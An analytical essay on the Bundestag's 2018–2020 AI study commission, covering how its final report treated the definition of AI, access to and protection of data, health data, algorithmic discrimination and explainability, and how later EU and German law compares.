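# How the Bundestag's AI commission (2018–2020) treated the definition of AI, data, bias, explainability and "AI made in Europe"

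## The commission, its report and its description of AI

The Study Commission on Artificial Intelligence was an advisory body of the Bundestag, the German federal parliament, and worked from 2018 to 2020. Nineteen members of parliament and nineteen outside experts sat on it. Their task was to examine the effects of AI on society, the economy and the environment, and to recommend action to lawmakers. They delivered their final report of roughly 800 pages, printed paper 19/23700, on 28 October 2020. It consists of a general report on questions common to all uses of AI, followed by six reports on single fields, such as health and mobility. The general report opens with a chapter on what the commission meant by "AI".

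### A commission that advises and cannot legislate

The Bundestag sets up a study commission (*Enquete-Kommission*) under paragraph 56 of its rules of procedure to prepare decisions on large and complicated subjects. According to a Bundestag guide, the main difference from a permanent committee is that people from outside parliament work on the subject with the same rights as members of parliament. A study commission can make recommendations but cannot introduce a bill, and parliament may rethink its proposals and pass them to the specialised committees, according to the Bundestag's *Tasks of study commissions*. The 2020 report was therefore not binding.

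Official documents differ by two days on when the commission was founded. The Bundestag (2020) dates the mandate to 26 June 2018 in its executive summary of the report, but its stenographic record, *Plenarprotokoll 19/42* (2018), places the debate on the motion on 28 June. In a press release dated 28 June, *Künstliche Intelligenz ist was wir daraus machen*, Sören Bartol (2018) announced that parliament had set up the commission "today". The earlier date is probably the one printed on the motion. The governing Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and Social Democrats (SPD) tabled the motion with the Liberals (FDP) and the Left from the opposition. The Greens and the right-wing AfD did not sign it, but both had seats on the commission.

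The party groups chose the experts. The FDP put forward the computational linguist Aljoscha Burchardt, who belonged to no party. In a panel discussion printed as FIfF-Kommunikation's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2019), Burchardt described the opening session, at which 38 people introduced themselves. The politicians had backgrounds in business, law or theology, and the experts were mostly technical people, with some from civil society. The moderator, Constanze Kurz, who had sat on an earlier study commission, added that this commission advised only parliament, while the Data Ethics Commission and the Digital Council, which were also working on AI in those years, belonged to the government.

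Members disagreed from the start about whether the public should be able to watch. The Greens moved to open every sitting, but the CDU/CSU and SPD voted the motion down, as Lisa Brüßler reported in the parliamentary weekly *Das Parlament*. Burchardt sided with the majority, arguing that politicians and scientists sometimes need to think aloud without an employer watching on television. The commission did publish the experts' presentations, open an online platform for citizens in spring 2020 and stream the presentation of its findings that September.

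By then the members had moved most of their work to video conferences because of the pandemic, and had cancelled a trip to Russia and Finland. The commission and its project groups held 94 meetings in total, according to Schröder and Röspel (2020), a compilation, made for trade union readers, of passages from the report. Lothar Schröder is a trade unionist who sat on the commission as an expert, and René Röspel was an SPD member of parliament. They chose the passages partly for relevance to working life and partly by Schröder's own preferences, but left the wording unchanged and gave the page of each.

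The report's 800 pages also contain 71 dissenting opinions, written by members who rejected particular passages, and 6 replies to them. The CDU/CSU group dissented from the executive summary's chapters on data and on people and society, and the Left from its chapter on business and work. The phrase "the Study Commission recommends" therefore does not always mean that all 38 members agreed. Röspel (2020), in *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung*, described the disagreement mildly, saying that the members had debated, analysed and "sometimes also argued".

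### One general report, six fields

In autumn 2018 the commission had not yet decided how to divide its work. Burchardt mentioned dividing it by ministry, by technology or by area of application. The members chose areas of application and formed six project groups, on business, government, health, work (with education and research), mobility, and the media. The Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020) shows that each of the parliament's six party groups chaired one project group. The Left, for instance, chaired the one on government, and the AfD chaired the one on the media.

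The general report (*Mantelbericht*) is printed first but was developed later. After the project groups had discussed their fields, the members jointly picked out the topics that had come up in all of them. These became the chapters of the general report: the term AI, data, discrimination, risk, law, ethics, society, ecological sustainability, research, and a last chapter on AI and the coronavirus. The general report therefore records what the commission took to be true of AI across fields, whether in hospitals, tax offices or newsrooms, and every such statement depends on what "AI" covers.

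### A description in place of a definition

At the outset, Burchardt had expected the commission to define, among other things, what everybody was talking about. Members repeatedly criticised the term "AI" as awkward, emotionally charged and likely to raise exaggerated hopes and fears. According to the Bundestag's executive summary, the commission "deliberately refrained from defining AI itself". It agreed on a description instead and called the chapter a clarification of the term.

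The description, on page 48, still comes close to a definition. In the wording that Schröder and Röspel reproduce, AI systems are intelligent systems that humans have designed and that consist of hardware, software or both. They are meant to solve complex problems and tasks in interaction with, and for, the digital or physical world. To do this, they capture, process and analyse data and behave in a way suited to the task. The commission calls a system embodied AI when it acts on its surroundings through a technical body, as a robot does.

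The description is circular to the extent that it relies on the word "intelligent". An ordinary heating controller is designed by people and consists of hardware and software. It captures the room temperature, processes the reading and switches the boiler on or off, which is suitable behaviour for a task in the physical world. Only the words "intelligent" and "complex" exclude it, and the description gives no test for either. To apply the description to a doubtful case, a reader must already know which systems count as intelligent, which a definition of artificial intelligence ought to settle.

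This probably matters little for the commission's purpose. A definition has to be sharp when a duty, a fine or a licence depends on it, and none depended on this one. The description also has the merit of being based on what systems do with data, without reference to consciousness or understanding. In the later chapter on ethics, the members even warn readers that words such as "learning" and "judging" should not lead them to expect of machines what they would expect of a person. It is a little odd that the members did not apply the same caution to "intelligent".

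### Two steps that narrow the subject

The commission then made its subject smaller, twice, on page 50.

First, the commission confined itself to weak AI, which in this debate means systems limited to particular tasks, such as translating text or finding tumours in images. Strong AI would have the general abilities of a human being. The two terms date from the 1980s, according to Plattform Lernende Systeme's *KI Kompakt AGI* (2025), and the federal government had used them in its AI strategy of November 2018. The commission wanted to deal with systems already in use or realistically expected to be in use within a few years, which was a sensible choice for a body that had to recommend laws. Only 6 per cent of German companies used AI in 2020, the project group on work reported in the Bundestag's *Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2020).

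The second step, less conspicuous but with larger consequences, is the report's focus on learning AI systems. From page 50 on, the commission uses "AI system" to mean "learning AI system". People give such a system a starting configuration, and it then learns from data how to solve a problem, adapting the way it works as it does so. The commission adds that people often find the system's behaviour hard to follow.

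(One detail in that account needs care. The commission describes the adaptation as continuous. Many learning systems do not go on learning once they are in use: the developer trains them, fixes the result and ships it, and they behave according to the same settings until the next version. Readers should not picture every AI system in the report as one that changes from day to day.)

The convention on page 50 leaves out rule-based systems, in which people write the knowledge down themselves, typically as a long set of statements of the form "if this holds, then do that". In an expert system, the classic case, specialists put what they know about, say, an illness or a tax law into rules, and a program draws conclusions from them. Such programs made up much of AI for decades. The first page of the Bundestag's executive summary cites chess as something AI has long done better than humans. But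 IBM's Deep Blue, which in 1997 became the first computer to beat a reigning world champion in a match, relied mostly on search and on criteria for good positions that people had worked out. It would hardly count as an AI system under this convention.

The omission is defensible, because nearly all the systems that had made AI a political subject by 2018 learned from data. The five causes that the commission lists for AI's rise also fit such systems best: digitisation with its large stores of data, exponentially growing computing power, networks, better hardware, and algorithms mature enough for the market. But the convention makes access to data and traceability central questions of AI policy, since a learning system cannot exist without data and is often opaque. Both problems are smaller with rule-based systems, because their makers need fewer examples and somebody can read the rules. Discrimination,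 however, can occur without any machine learning when an official writes an unfair rule by hand, and a recommendation addressed to "AI systems" in the report's sense does not cover that case.

At least one member, Burchardt, had thought the neglected branch of AI might be an opportunity for Germany. Burchardt argued in FIfF-Kommunikation that learning from huge amounts of data was a way to get the easy results, and that it made little sense to have a machine work out the laws of nature from data when physicists had already written them down. Burchardt hoped for German research that would need less data, be more transparent and rely more on knowledge, but conceded that this might sound scientifically naive.

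The commission also did not follow its own convention throughout. In the chapter on law, at pages 76 and 77, it restricts some official decisions to AI systems that reveal the considerations behind a result. It adds that classic expert systems meet this condition but learning systems so far have not. The passage makes sense only if "AI system" has the wider meaning given on page 48, because if the term covered only learning systems, no existing system would qualify. Readers therefore have to check which meaning applies in each chapter.

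### "Nowhere near" human abilities

The commission left strong AI aside because of how it judged the state of the technology. It wrote on page 50 that no AI system of the day came even close to human abilities. Scientists disagreed about how close such systems could ever come, and such a development was considered very unlikely in the short or medium term.

The three claims are of different kinds and have aged differently. The first, which described 2020, must have meant the range of things that one person can do and one machine could not. Given the executive summary's remarks on chess, it cannot have meant single skills. The claim was defensible at the time, though there was already a sign of change. In May 2020 the American company OpenAI had presented GPT-3, a language model that could translate, answer questions and write simple programs without separate training for each.

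The first claim, that AI was "not even near" human abilities as a whole, is wrong in late 2026. A single model now holds conversations, writes and repairs software on its own for hours, and finds proofs for mathematical problems that had defeated people for decades. These models still do badly, or cannot do, some things that most adults do easily, especially with their hands. Whether they have reached human abilities as a whole is therefore open to argument, partly because people mean very different things by "artificial general intelligence", the current name for what the commission called strong AI, as Plattform Lernende Systeme complains. Six years is the medium term on most readings, so the forecast has failed at least in part. The commission can hardly be blamed for sharing what was then a common view, but it used that view to decide what to leave out of its 800-page report.

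The division into weak and strong AI had another weakness, which did not depend on any forecast. A system that does many things well, but not everything, fits neither category. In *Charakterisierung von schwacher und starker Künstlicher Intelligenz*, Röser (2021) tried to classify three products: the translation service DeepL, an app that tracks the mood of a company's staff, and a system for diagnosing skin cancer. They did not always fit cleanly, and Röser proposed a third category, "medium AI". A working paper that grew out of a bachelor's thesis and covered three products is slight evidence, and the term "medium" explains little. Still, the most widely used systems ended up in the gap Röser identified.

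### The AI Act's line

The European Union adopted the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in June 2024. Its lawmakers had to do more than clarify the term "AI", because companies needed to know whether the law applied to them. Germany was still deciding how to implement the Act two years later, when the responsible Bundestag committee reported on the implementing bill in *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026).

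Article 3 of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can operate with varying levels of autonomy and may keep adapting after deployment. For explicit or implicit objectives, the system infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments.

Much of the Act's definition resembles the commission's description on page 48, since both refer to a machine, input data and an effect on the physical or digital world. To distinguish AI from other systems, however, the Act uses "infers" instead of "intelligent". It says that a system may adapt after deployment, so it also covers a model that stops learning before release. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the head of the Act, exclude systems that only execute rules laid down by people but include systems that draw inferences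 from encoded knowledge. The Act therefore covers some rule-based systems, while the commission's convention excludes them all.

| Example | Description on p. 48 | "AI system" from p. 50 on | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist that a program works through step by step | Unclear: is it "intelligent"? | No | No |
| Expert system drawing conclusions from encoded knowledge | Yes | No | Yes |
| Image recognition trained on data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
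| Large language model usable for many tasks | Yes | Yes, and "weak" by default | A category of its own: general-purpose AI model |

"Infers" is not perfectly precise either. Lawyers can argue about when a program stops executing and starts inferring, and a sophisticated checklist will be hard to classify. But unlike whether a program is intelligent, this is a question about how the program works, so an engineer can help to answer it.

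The last row of the table, the general-purpose AI model, has no counterpart in the commission's scheme. The Act defines it as a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different applications. This definition depends on the range of tasks the model can do, so nobody has to decide whether it equals a human being. The Act also distinguishes the model from an AI system, which needs further components, such as a user interface. Lawmakers could therefore place duties on the company that builds the model before anyone has decided whether it will be used in a hospital, a tax office or a newsroom. The commission had divided its work by those fields, on the assumption, reasonable in 2018, that each would have its own AI systems.

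## Data: access, sharing and protection

Nearly everything the commission hoped to gain from learning systems depended on data. In its chapter on competition law (pp. 71–72), the commission wrote that companies with large stores of data have an advantage in using AI, and that competitors with little data find it hard or impossible to challenge them, mainly because they cannot access the stronger company's data. Schröder and Röspel reprint the passage.

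Smaller companies could respond by pooling their data. According to the commission, such plans often fail because the partners risk breaking competition law, which forbids rivals to coordinate their market behaviour. Pooling machine readings is usually harmless, but a pool that includes prices or order volumes lets every member see what the others are doing. A company that misjudges the difference can be fined up to a tenth of its turnover, so keeping its data to itself is safer.

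The passage does not give figures on how many projects failed for this reason. Companies also withhold data to protect trade secrets or because they expect a partner to profit more than they do, and legal clarity does not solve those problems. Still, the Bundestag removed part of the legal obstacle within three months. Since January 2021, companies with a substantial interest in working with a competitor can require the Federal Cartel Office to decide within six months whether it sees grounds to intervene.

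### Voluntary sharing or a right to data

For data outside government, the executive summary published by the Bundestag proposes promoting voluntary sharing or policies on access rights. The difference matters because a data-rich company can keep its advantage under a voluntary scheme by declining to take part, whereas an access right obliges it to share some of its data. The commission's own diagnosis supports an access right, but the summary leaves the choice open. In the debate on the report, printed in the Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht 189. Sitzung* (2020), Petra Sitte of the Left wanted firmer action and called for regulation of the platform market, arguing that individual German AI products could never compete with the concentration of power in the data economy.

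For companies willing to share data, the commission recommended trust centres and data cooperatives. A trust centre is a neutral body that takes in the partners' data, checks them and gives each partner access on agreed terms, so that nobody has to hand raw data to a rival. In a cooperative, the members run the pool together. The business project group had already discussed such "data spaces" in the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2019). The commission hoped that pools would also reduce the lead of Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft. That was optimistic, because machine-tool makers who pool their readings can build better maintenance software but still will not know what people search for or buy.

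The European Union has since legislated on both data sharing and access. The Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, sets rules for neutral data intermediaries and forbids them to use the data for their own ends. Under the Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, anyone who uses a connected product, such as a car or a milking robot, can demand the data it generates and have them passed to another company, such as an independent repair shop, but not to the largest platforms. Since 12 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to design new products so that users can access the data directly, where relevant and technically feasible.

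This goes well beyond voluntary sharing, but it does not address much of the problem that the commission described. The right covers data from devices, so it applies to little of the data that search engines and social networks hold. Recipients also may not use the data to develop a competing product.

The law is also probably no clearer to a small company than it was in 2020. In August 2025 the legal newsletter of the German research network, DFN (2025), described a steadily growing mass of data laws, most of which cover only specific areas, and reported that the governing coalition planned to make the law more uniform. In *Datenrecht*, Hoeren and Pinelli (2026) aim to guide practising lawyers through what they call a thicket of European legislation. Their textbook dates from November 2024 and already has a supplement dated August 2026.

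### Standards, open data and shared infrastructure

Access to data is of little use if the data are incompatible. One hospital may record blood sugar in milligrams per decilitre and another in millimoles per litre, and a program that learns from both without converting the units will draw wrong conclusions. The commission therefore wanted common standards, so that data could be used together without being moved to one place. It named projects to support, including International Data Spaces, an initiative for exchanging data between companies on terms the data's owner sets.

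The commission also made a recommendation on open data, which public bodies publish for anyone to reuse. It found the federal, state and European rules extremely varied and wanted lawmakers to develop them further, with an emphasis on fundamental rights and as an alternative to the Chinese and American models. The federal government responded in February 2021 with a data strategy whose first chapter covers making data accessible, using it and sharing it (Bundesregierung, 2021). The Data Use Act followed that July. It regulates how people may reuse public data that is already available, but gives nobody a right to have an authority publish more.

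The commission also counted on two infrastructure projects. The National Research Data Infrastructure brings universities and institutes together by discipline, so that they store and describe research data in ways that others can use. The German government had launched the more ambitious GAIA-X as a European initiative for a networked data infrastructure. It was meant to connect many European providers through common rules, so that a customer could move data between them and know who had access. The commission wanted to use public procurement to help reduce dependence on providers outside the EU.

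GAIA-X is now an association in Brussels that writes specifications and awards labels to services that meet them. It never became a European rival to the American cloud companies, some of which are members. Some industries have built on its rules, notably the car makers and suppliers in the data network Catena-X. American companies still hold most of the European cloud market, so the dependence that worried the commission remains.

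### Anonymising data and undoing it

The commission expected that trusted methods of anonymisation and pseudonymisation would increase the amount of training data. To anonymise data is to remove the link to a person for good. To pseudonymise them is to replace the name with a code and keep the key somewhere else. The difference matters because EU data protection law does not apply to anonymous data, while pseudonymised data generally remain personal. The commission's conclusion is therefore a little strange: from its hopes for both methods, it derived a recommendation for trust structures for *non-personal* data, which would exclude most pseudonymised data. (The EU's Court of Justice has since softened the rule. In September 2025 it held that such data need not be personal for a recipient who has no means of identifying anyone.)

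Anonymised data can also be traced back to individuals. In the 1990s the American computer scientist Latanya Sweeney identified the governor of Massachusetts in supposedly anonymous hospital data by matching date of birth, sex and postcode with the electoral roll. The commission noted on page 78 that such attempts were not a criminal offence in Germany, and recommended examining whether deliberate de-anonymisation should become one. It was right to be cautious. A penalty would deter some people, but matching files on a private computer is hard to detect, and a broad offence would threaten researchers who test whether anonymisation works. Britain created such an offence in 2018, with a defence for that kind of testing.

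AI models have made anonymisation harder still. The German data protection commissioner opened a consultation in 2025 with the thesis that complete anonymisation is usually not reliably possible for AI models because of the amount of training data. If this is right, developers of large models cannot avoid data protection law by removing names. The digital policy association D64 quotes and criticises the thesis in its response, *Konsultation zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen* (2025).

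### Health data: from consent to objection

Members agreed more on health than on most subjects. In the Bundestag debate, Daniela Kolbe (SPD), who had chaired the commission, called the health part of the report extremely consensual, and speakers for the FDP and the Greens also praised it.

The health project group had set out its plan by December 2019 in an interim summary published by the Bundestag. Patients would decide how much of their data, if any, to release for research, and could later withdraw the release. Decentralised trust centres would then anonymise or pseudonymise the data, and a national register, or a network of registers, would make them available to researchers. (The official English summary of the final report has "decentralised registers" where the group's German text has trust centres.) The group also wanted the federal government and the states to harmonise their data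 protection rules quickly, because a study involving hospitals in several states has to satisfy several sets of rules. TMF (2019), an umbrella organisation for medical research networks, welcomed the plan and pressed for prompt talks on harmonising the rules.

For a short time, German law was close to the recommendation. An act that took effect in October 2020 allowed patients, from 2023, to release data from their electronic patient record by consent. But people had to apply for a record, and by early 2024 only about 1 per cent of those with statutory health insurance had one.

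Parliament then changed the default from opt-in to opt-out. The Bundestag's health committee held its public hearing on the Health Data Use Act in November 2023 (*Wortprotokoll der 93. Sitzung*, 2023), and the act came into force in March 2024. Under the act and a companion law, insurers create a record for everyone who does not object, and pseudonymised data from the records go to a national research data centre unless the patient objects to that as well. The EU's European Health Data Space regulation followed in 2025, and its rules on research use mostly apply from March 2029.

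| | Study Commission, 2020 | German law since 2024 | European Health Data Space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Patient agrees | Record data: unless the patient objects. Insurers' billing data: no right to object | Unless the person objects, with exceptions for some public purposes |
| Change of mind | Patient can withdraw | Patient can object later | Person can object later and reverse the objection |
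| Choice of degree | Patient decides how much to release | Patient can limit the objection to certain purposes | Member states organise the procedure |
| Access for researchers | National register or network of registers | National research data centre | National access bodies, through secure computing environments |

The institutions largely match what the commission wanted. The act also lets one data protection authority lead on research projects that cross state borders, which goes some way towards harmonisation. The committee report printed by the Bundestag adds a simpler procedure for linking the states' cancer registries with the research data, and a duty to publish for care providers that do research. The act forbids users of the research data to identify the people in them, so lawmakers acted on the concern about de-anonymisation in this one field.

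However, the law departs from the commission's recommendation on consent. The commission spoke of patients releasing their data, and a patient who has never heard of the research centre has not done so. There is a serious argument for the change. If the data includes only people who actively agree, the old, the poor and the very ill may be missing, and a system trained on it can work worse for them. Many patients would also probably agree if asked. But a right to object protects only those who know they have it, and German law offers no such right for billing data. Constanze Kurz, who had moderated the 2019 panel discussion on the commission, went to court over the billing data in 2022.

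Revoking consent also has a limited effect. A research centre can stop passing on a patient's data, but this does not change models already trained on the data.

Germany is now adapting its law to the European rules. In May 2026 the Koordinierungsgruppe GFDI (2026) commented on a ministry draft known as GeDIG, with sections on the duties of health data holders, on secure computing environments and on a register for the rights of the people concerned.

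### Can voluntary codes settle the law?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had applied for only a month when the Bundestag set up the commission. The commission wanted to keep the GDPR's balance between data protection and innovation, but it saw legal uncertainties in applying the rules to AI. For example, it was unclear whether a developer may train a model on personal data without asking each person, and what a right to deletion means when the information is spread across a model's internal settings.

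The commission wanted to settle such questions partly through codes of conduct and certification, both of which the GDPR provides for. An industry association writes a code on how its members will apply the law, and a data protection authority approves it. Before issuing a certificate, an authority or an accredited body examines how a company handles personal data. The commission also wanted an evaluation after five years and, if necessary, legislation to replace the codes.

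A code of conduct can settle questions of method, such as how to store the key when companies agree that pseudonymisation is required. An approved code is also useful evidence in a dispute. But it cannot settle whether a use of data is lawful, because an authority's approval does not bind the courts. People who think a company has misused their data can still sue it, whatever code it has signed.

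That question went to court in May 2025, when a consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on users' public posts. The court refused, holding that Meta had a legitimate interest and that users could object. DFN (2025) summed up the ruling in a headline in its October newsletter, "Without an objection, everything is allowed". The ruling was provisional because it came in urgent proceedings, but it gave companies more guidance on the legality of training than any voluntary commitment could have.

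By the end of 2025, just after the commission's five years had run out, consumer advocates were also looking to legislation. *Gutachten „KI-Rechtsgrundlage“* (Hense and Wagner 2025), a legal opinion for the federation of consumer organisations, proposed a statutory basis for processing personal data when developing and using AI. The commission was right to plan in case codes fell short, but five years was a long time to wait to learn whether training is lawful at all.

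### The dissent on data and the proposed GDPR changes

Fourteen of the 38 members rejected the summary's chapter on data and the legal recommendations in chapter 5.7, which contain the passages on the GDPR and de-anonymisation. Eight were CDU/CSU members of parliament: Marc Biadacz, Hansjörg Durz, Ronja Kemmer, Jan Metzler, Stefan Sauer (who had been the commission's deputy chair), Claudia Schmidtke, Andreas Steier and Nadine Schön. The other six were the experts Sebastian Wieczorek, Susanne Dehmel, Wolfgang Ecker, Alexander Filipović, Antonio Krüger and Jörg Müller-Lietzkow.

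In the Bundestag debate, Schön presented the group's view that Germany should move from data minimisation (*Datensparsamkeit*) to "data care" (*Datensorgfalt*), with data pools and data trustees, while still protecting people's personal rights. Schön said the group had argued for this in "our" dissenting opinion and did not name the chapters, but the dissent on data is the most likely one. On the day the report appeared, the industry association Bitkom (2020) also called for data availability and data sovereignty in place of data minimisation. Dehmel came from Bitkom, as a photo caption in the Bundestag's *Übergabe von Berichten* (2020) shows.

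The majority and the dissenters made similar recommendations on data pools and trustees but disagreed about data minimisation, the principle that an organisation may collect and use only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Minimisation is one of the GDPR's basic principles, and the majority had insisted that any clarification leave those principles unchanged. The dissenters were right that developers of learning systems often cannot tell in advance which data will prove useful. But "care" applies only after someone has collected the data, whereas minimisation keeps unneeded data from being collected at all, so that it cannot leak.

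The European Commission has since moved some way towards the dissenters' position. On 19 November 2025 it proposed a new Article 88c of the GDPR that would let developers rely on their legitimate interest to use personal data for AI, subject to safeguards and a right to object. It also proposed changing Article 9 to permit some sensitive data, such as data on health or religion, that remain in training material despite efforts to keep them out. The Deutscher Anwaltverein, the German bar association, welcomed the attempt in principle.

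The changes were still proposals in about June 2026, when a Bundestag committee considered a motion asking the government to oppose any GDPR exceptions for AI. The CDU/CSU, the SPD and the AfD rejected it against the votes of the Greens and the Left. The SPD had not joined the dissent in 2020, but as a governing party it may have voted against the motion more out of coalition discipline than conviction. The federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2026), had argued in March that citizens' trust in data-driven technology depends largely on effective data protection. A data protection authority could be expected to hold this view, but the Study Commission had also described trust as the key to AI's economic success.

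## Discrimination, transparency and explainability

A learning system picks up the patterns in its training data, including the results of earlier unfairness, so better access to data does not by itself make the system fair. In the same month as the commission's report, the Bundestag's technology assessment office published an overview of the problem, *Mögliche Diskriminierung durch algorithmische Entscheidungssysteme und maschinelles Lernen* (Kolleck and Orwat, 2020). It defines discrimination as treating people unequally, or treating unlike people equally, without justification. A minimum age for driving treats people unequally, but few would call it discrimination.

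### How a learning system comes to discriminate

One cause of discrimination is skewed data. Face recognition systems common in the United States made most of their mistakes with women and dark-skinned people, probably in part because developers had trained them largely on pictures of light-skinned men. When the police search a database with such a system, a false match can put an innocent person under suspicion, and this risk is higher for the groups the system recognises badly.

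Discrimination can also arise when a system learns from past decisions. If a company trains a system on hiring decisions in which its managers preferred men, the system will favour men too, even though nobody programmed it to. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had given up an experimental recruiting tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's".

Deleting the applicant's sex or origin from the data does not reliably prevent discrimination, because other details can act as stand-ins. A postcode may indicate origin, and a gap in employment may indicate motherhood. People use stand-ins too. Lawmakers, for example, use age as a sign of maturity when they restrict the sale of alcohol. But they chose age openly, whereas a learning system can find stand-ins among hundreds of details without anyone noticing.

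Data can also mislead when it is incomplete. Kolleck and Orwat describe a hospital system that rated pneumonia patients with chronic illnesses as less likely to die than patients with pneumonia alone. The chronically ill patients had survived more often because doctors had treated them intensively, but the system had no usable record of that treatment. A hospital that relied on these ratings would have withheld the care that kept these patients alive.

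It can be hard to tell whether unequal treatment is discrimination, even when the formula behind it is public. The Austrian employment service published the formula it used to sort job seekers into three groups by their prospects. Being a woman lowered the score, and caring for children or relatives lowered it further, but only for women. The service gave the most support to the middle group, so a lower score could bring a woman more help by moving her into that group, or less by moving her into the bottom one. Kolleck and Orwat concluded that whether this was discrimination depended on how the service used the result as well as on the formula.

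### Checking both the machine and the official

The commission thought researchers already knew a good deal about detecting and preventing discrimination. In chapter 3.5 of the general report, it recommended moving this knowledge into everyday software development as quickly and widely as possible, with researchers overseeing the transfer. The recommendation was sensible, but developers with the right tools still have to decide what to measure.

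The American program COMPAS, which estimates whether offenders will reoffend, shows the difficulty. Kolleck and Orwat write that 45 per cent of black people in the high-risk group did not reoffend, against 24 per cent of white people. They appear to have mixed up the groups the percentages refer to. In the 2016 analysis by the news organisation ProPublica that made the case famous, of the black defendants who did not reoffend, 45 per cent had been rated medium or high risk. Of the defendants rated medium or high risk, 37 per cent of black and 41 per cent of white defendants did not reoffend.

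The rating was therefore about equally reliable for both groups, but law-abiding black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to receive a bad rating. Both results bear on fairness, but when recorded reoffending differs between groups, an imperfect program generally cannot equalise both the reliability of its ratings and the rates of both kinds of error. Somebody has to choose which to equalise, and it is better not to leave that choice to a programmer. The project group on government wanted authorities to define their measures of fairness when buying and introducing a system (p. 198). It also wanted associations of citizens and disabled people to take part early, when authorities set criteria and select data (p. 200).

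In the executive summary published by the Bundestag, the commission also recommended requiring authorities to review state systems regularly for discrimination where fundamental rights need protection and equal treatment is especially important, as with social benefits. The review should cover both the machine's result and the final human decision.

A hypothetical example shows why authorities need to check both. Two groups of 1,000 applicants are equally qualified for a benefit. An official decides on each application after seeing a machine's recommendation.

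| Constructed example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Machine advises refusal | 100 | 100 |
| Officials overturn the advice | 50 | 10 |
| Final refusals | 50 | 90 |

An inspector who looked only at the machine would find nothing wrong, since it treats the groups alike. But members of group B are 1.8 times as likely to be refused the benefit, because officials resolve doubts in group A's favour far more often. Officials can also hide a fault in the machine. If its recommendations were to refuse 50 people in group A and 90 in group B, and officials corrected 40 of the refusals in group B, both groups would end up with 50 refusals and the faulty machine would stay in use undetected until less careful officials took over.

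The review has practical problems that the summary does not discuss. An authority can only compare groups if it knows who belongs to them, so it may have to collect data on origin or disability that it would otherwise avoid collecting. Officials may also influence the machine's advice through the data they enter. Kolleck and Orwat cite individual studies suggesting that professionals sometimes adjust their entries until the result matches their own view. The recorded decision then matches the machine's advice, and comparing the two does not reveal the official's influence.

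The CDU/CSU group dissented from the summary's chapter on people and society, which contains these recommendations, but the twelve members who signed the dissent were probably objecting to something else in the chapter. Their dissent also covers a chapter on media markets, and the summary's passage on media markets proposes a digital tax on platforms.

### Why discretionary decisions need reasons

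The commission discussed opaque systems using the related terms traceability, which means that people can follow how a system reached a result, and explainability, which means that somebody can give reasons for that result. In chapter 5.6 (pp. 76–77), which Schröder and Röspel reprint in part, the commission argued that the need to give reasons limits how the state may use AI.

The argument starts from Article 19(4) of the German constitution, which lets people challenge state measures in court. What the court needs to know depends on the kind of decision. In a bound decision, the statute fixes the outcome once certain conditions are met, so a court can apply the statute itself and compare the results. In a discretionary decision, such as whether to order the demolition of an illegally built garage, the court may not replace the authority's choice with its own. It checks whether the authority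 weighed the right considerations and stayed within the limits of its discretion.

To review an authority's decision, a court must know the considerations on which it rests. The commission concluded that authorities may use only AI systems that reveal these considerations. Classic expert systems did so, but neural networks and learning systems "so far" did not. The commission ruled out such systems, as long as they remained black boxes, for discretionary decisions and for cases in which the law leaves an authority room for judgement, such as grading an exam.

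Three provisions, on taxes, social benefits and general administrative procedure, also limit full automation. The commission read them as allowing it only for bound decisions, where the authority has no discretion, and only if a statute expressly permits it. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, the provision on general procedure, explicitly excludes discretionary decisions. Even a perfectly explainable system could not take these over until lawmakers changed the statute.

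The project group on government went further than the general report, writing on page 201 that authorities could not currently use any learning component where they had to explain and justify a decision. German authorities have to give reasons for most written decisions, so this would exclude learning systems from many bound decisions too. The general report's position is more convincing, because a court can check a bound decision without knowing how a machine arrived at it.

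### When advice becomes the decision

Most AI in public offices was likely to advise officials. In 2020 no statute dealt specifically with this use, and the commission asked whether one was necessary. Under the German constitution, the state needs a statutory basis for measures that burden people. Advice burdens nobody when officials are free to ignore it, but it comes close to deciding the case if they typically follow it. The more reliably researchers could show that officials follow the AI's advice, the stronger the argument for a statute would be.

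The commission thus made a legal question depend on an empirical one that nobody had answered. It recommended studying how far AI recommendations limit officials' freedom to decide, and whether officials contradict them in everyday work. Psychologists had found that people sometimes trust machines too little and sometimes too much. Kolleck and Orwat mention "algorithm aversion", the tendency of people who have seen a machine make a mistake to trust it less than a human adviser who makes more mistakes. In other experiments, people followed wrong advice from a machine. A high rate of agreement alone proves little, since officials may agree because they are obedient or because the advice is good. A better test would be to plant errors in the advice and count how many the officials catch.

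Courts have since adopted similar reasoning in data protection law, where the GDPR in principle forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they seriously affect a person. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case on the German credit-scoring company Schufa, that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a bank draws strongly on it when refusing a loan. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied this test to the job-seeker system the same month and sent the case back to have the court below examine more closely how much advisers relied on the groups. Lawmakers have moved more slowly, though in 2022 Schleswig-Holstein passed a law on its authorities' use of such technology.

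### Have newer explanation methods changed the premise?

The premise that learning systems do not show how they reach their results was too broad even in 2020. The Austrian formula came from past data, and anyone could read it. The commission's own project group on business recommended hybrid systems that learn decision trees (p. 128), which are sequences of yes-or-no questions that an official can print and attach to the file.

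The premise was right about large neural networks. Some explanation methods for them estimate how much each detail contributed to a result, and others look for the smallest change that would have reversed it, such as 200 euros more income. These methods existed before 2020 and are useful to applicants. But they approximate the system's behaviour from outside, and two methods can explain the same case differently.

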